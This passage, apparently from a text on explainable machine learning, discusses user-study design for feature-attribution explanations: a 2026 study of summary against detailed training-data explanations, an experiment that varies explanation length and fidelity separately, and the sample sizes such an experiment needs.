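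A reader can also start with a summary and open the details when needed. The 2026 study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries of a model's training data with detailed explanations, shown either all at once or in stages. People who got the details in stages took in much more information but reported about the same mental load as those who got summaries. Showing all the details at once did not consistently help people criticise the data better than a summary did. People preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them, but that is poor evidence that the summaries told them enough. Explanations of single predictions may work differently, but the same design would be easy to try with a list of columns.

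### Varying size and fidelity separately

An experiment that tests whether brevity is worth the loss of fidelity has to vary length and fidelity separately. This is difficult because dropping components usually lowers fidelity. One solution is to choose predictions for which three of twelve columns already give a surrogate with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, under one fixed reference and set of masks. The other nine weights are then small, so showing them makes the explanation longer but hardly more faithful. Researchers could lower fidelity without changing the length by distorting the weights.

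| Columns shown | $R^2$ of about 0.9 | $R^2$ of about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | correct weights | distorted weights |
| 12 | correct weights | distorted weights |

Wrong weights may mislead people differently from missing columns. The experiment therefore also needs predictions for which cutting the list from twelve columns to three itself lowers the $R^2$ from 0.9 to 0.6. If people do better with the short list on those predictions, the shorter list is worth the loss of fidelity for that task.

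Each participant should predict outputs, look for errors and make decisions, sometimes under time pressure and sometimes without a time limit. The cases should include wrong predictions and a planted fault that only the longer list reveals. Including a group without explanations and a group with random ones would show whether the explanations help. The researchers should compare participants' confidence separately for right and wrong decisions.

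The experiment would also need about 900 independent decisions in each of the two groups compared to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. The 2026 audit had an average of about 415 decisions for each of its nine conditions, and many of those came from the same people.
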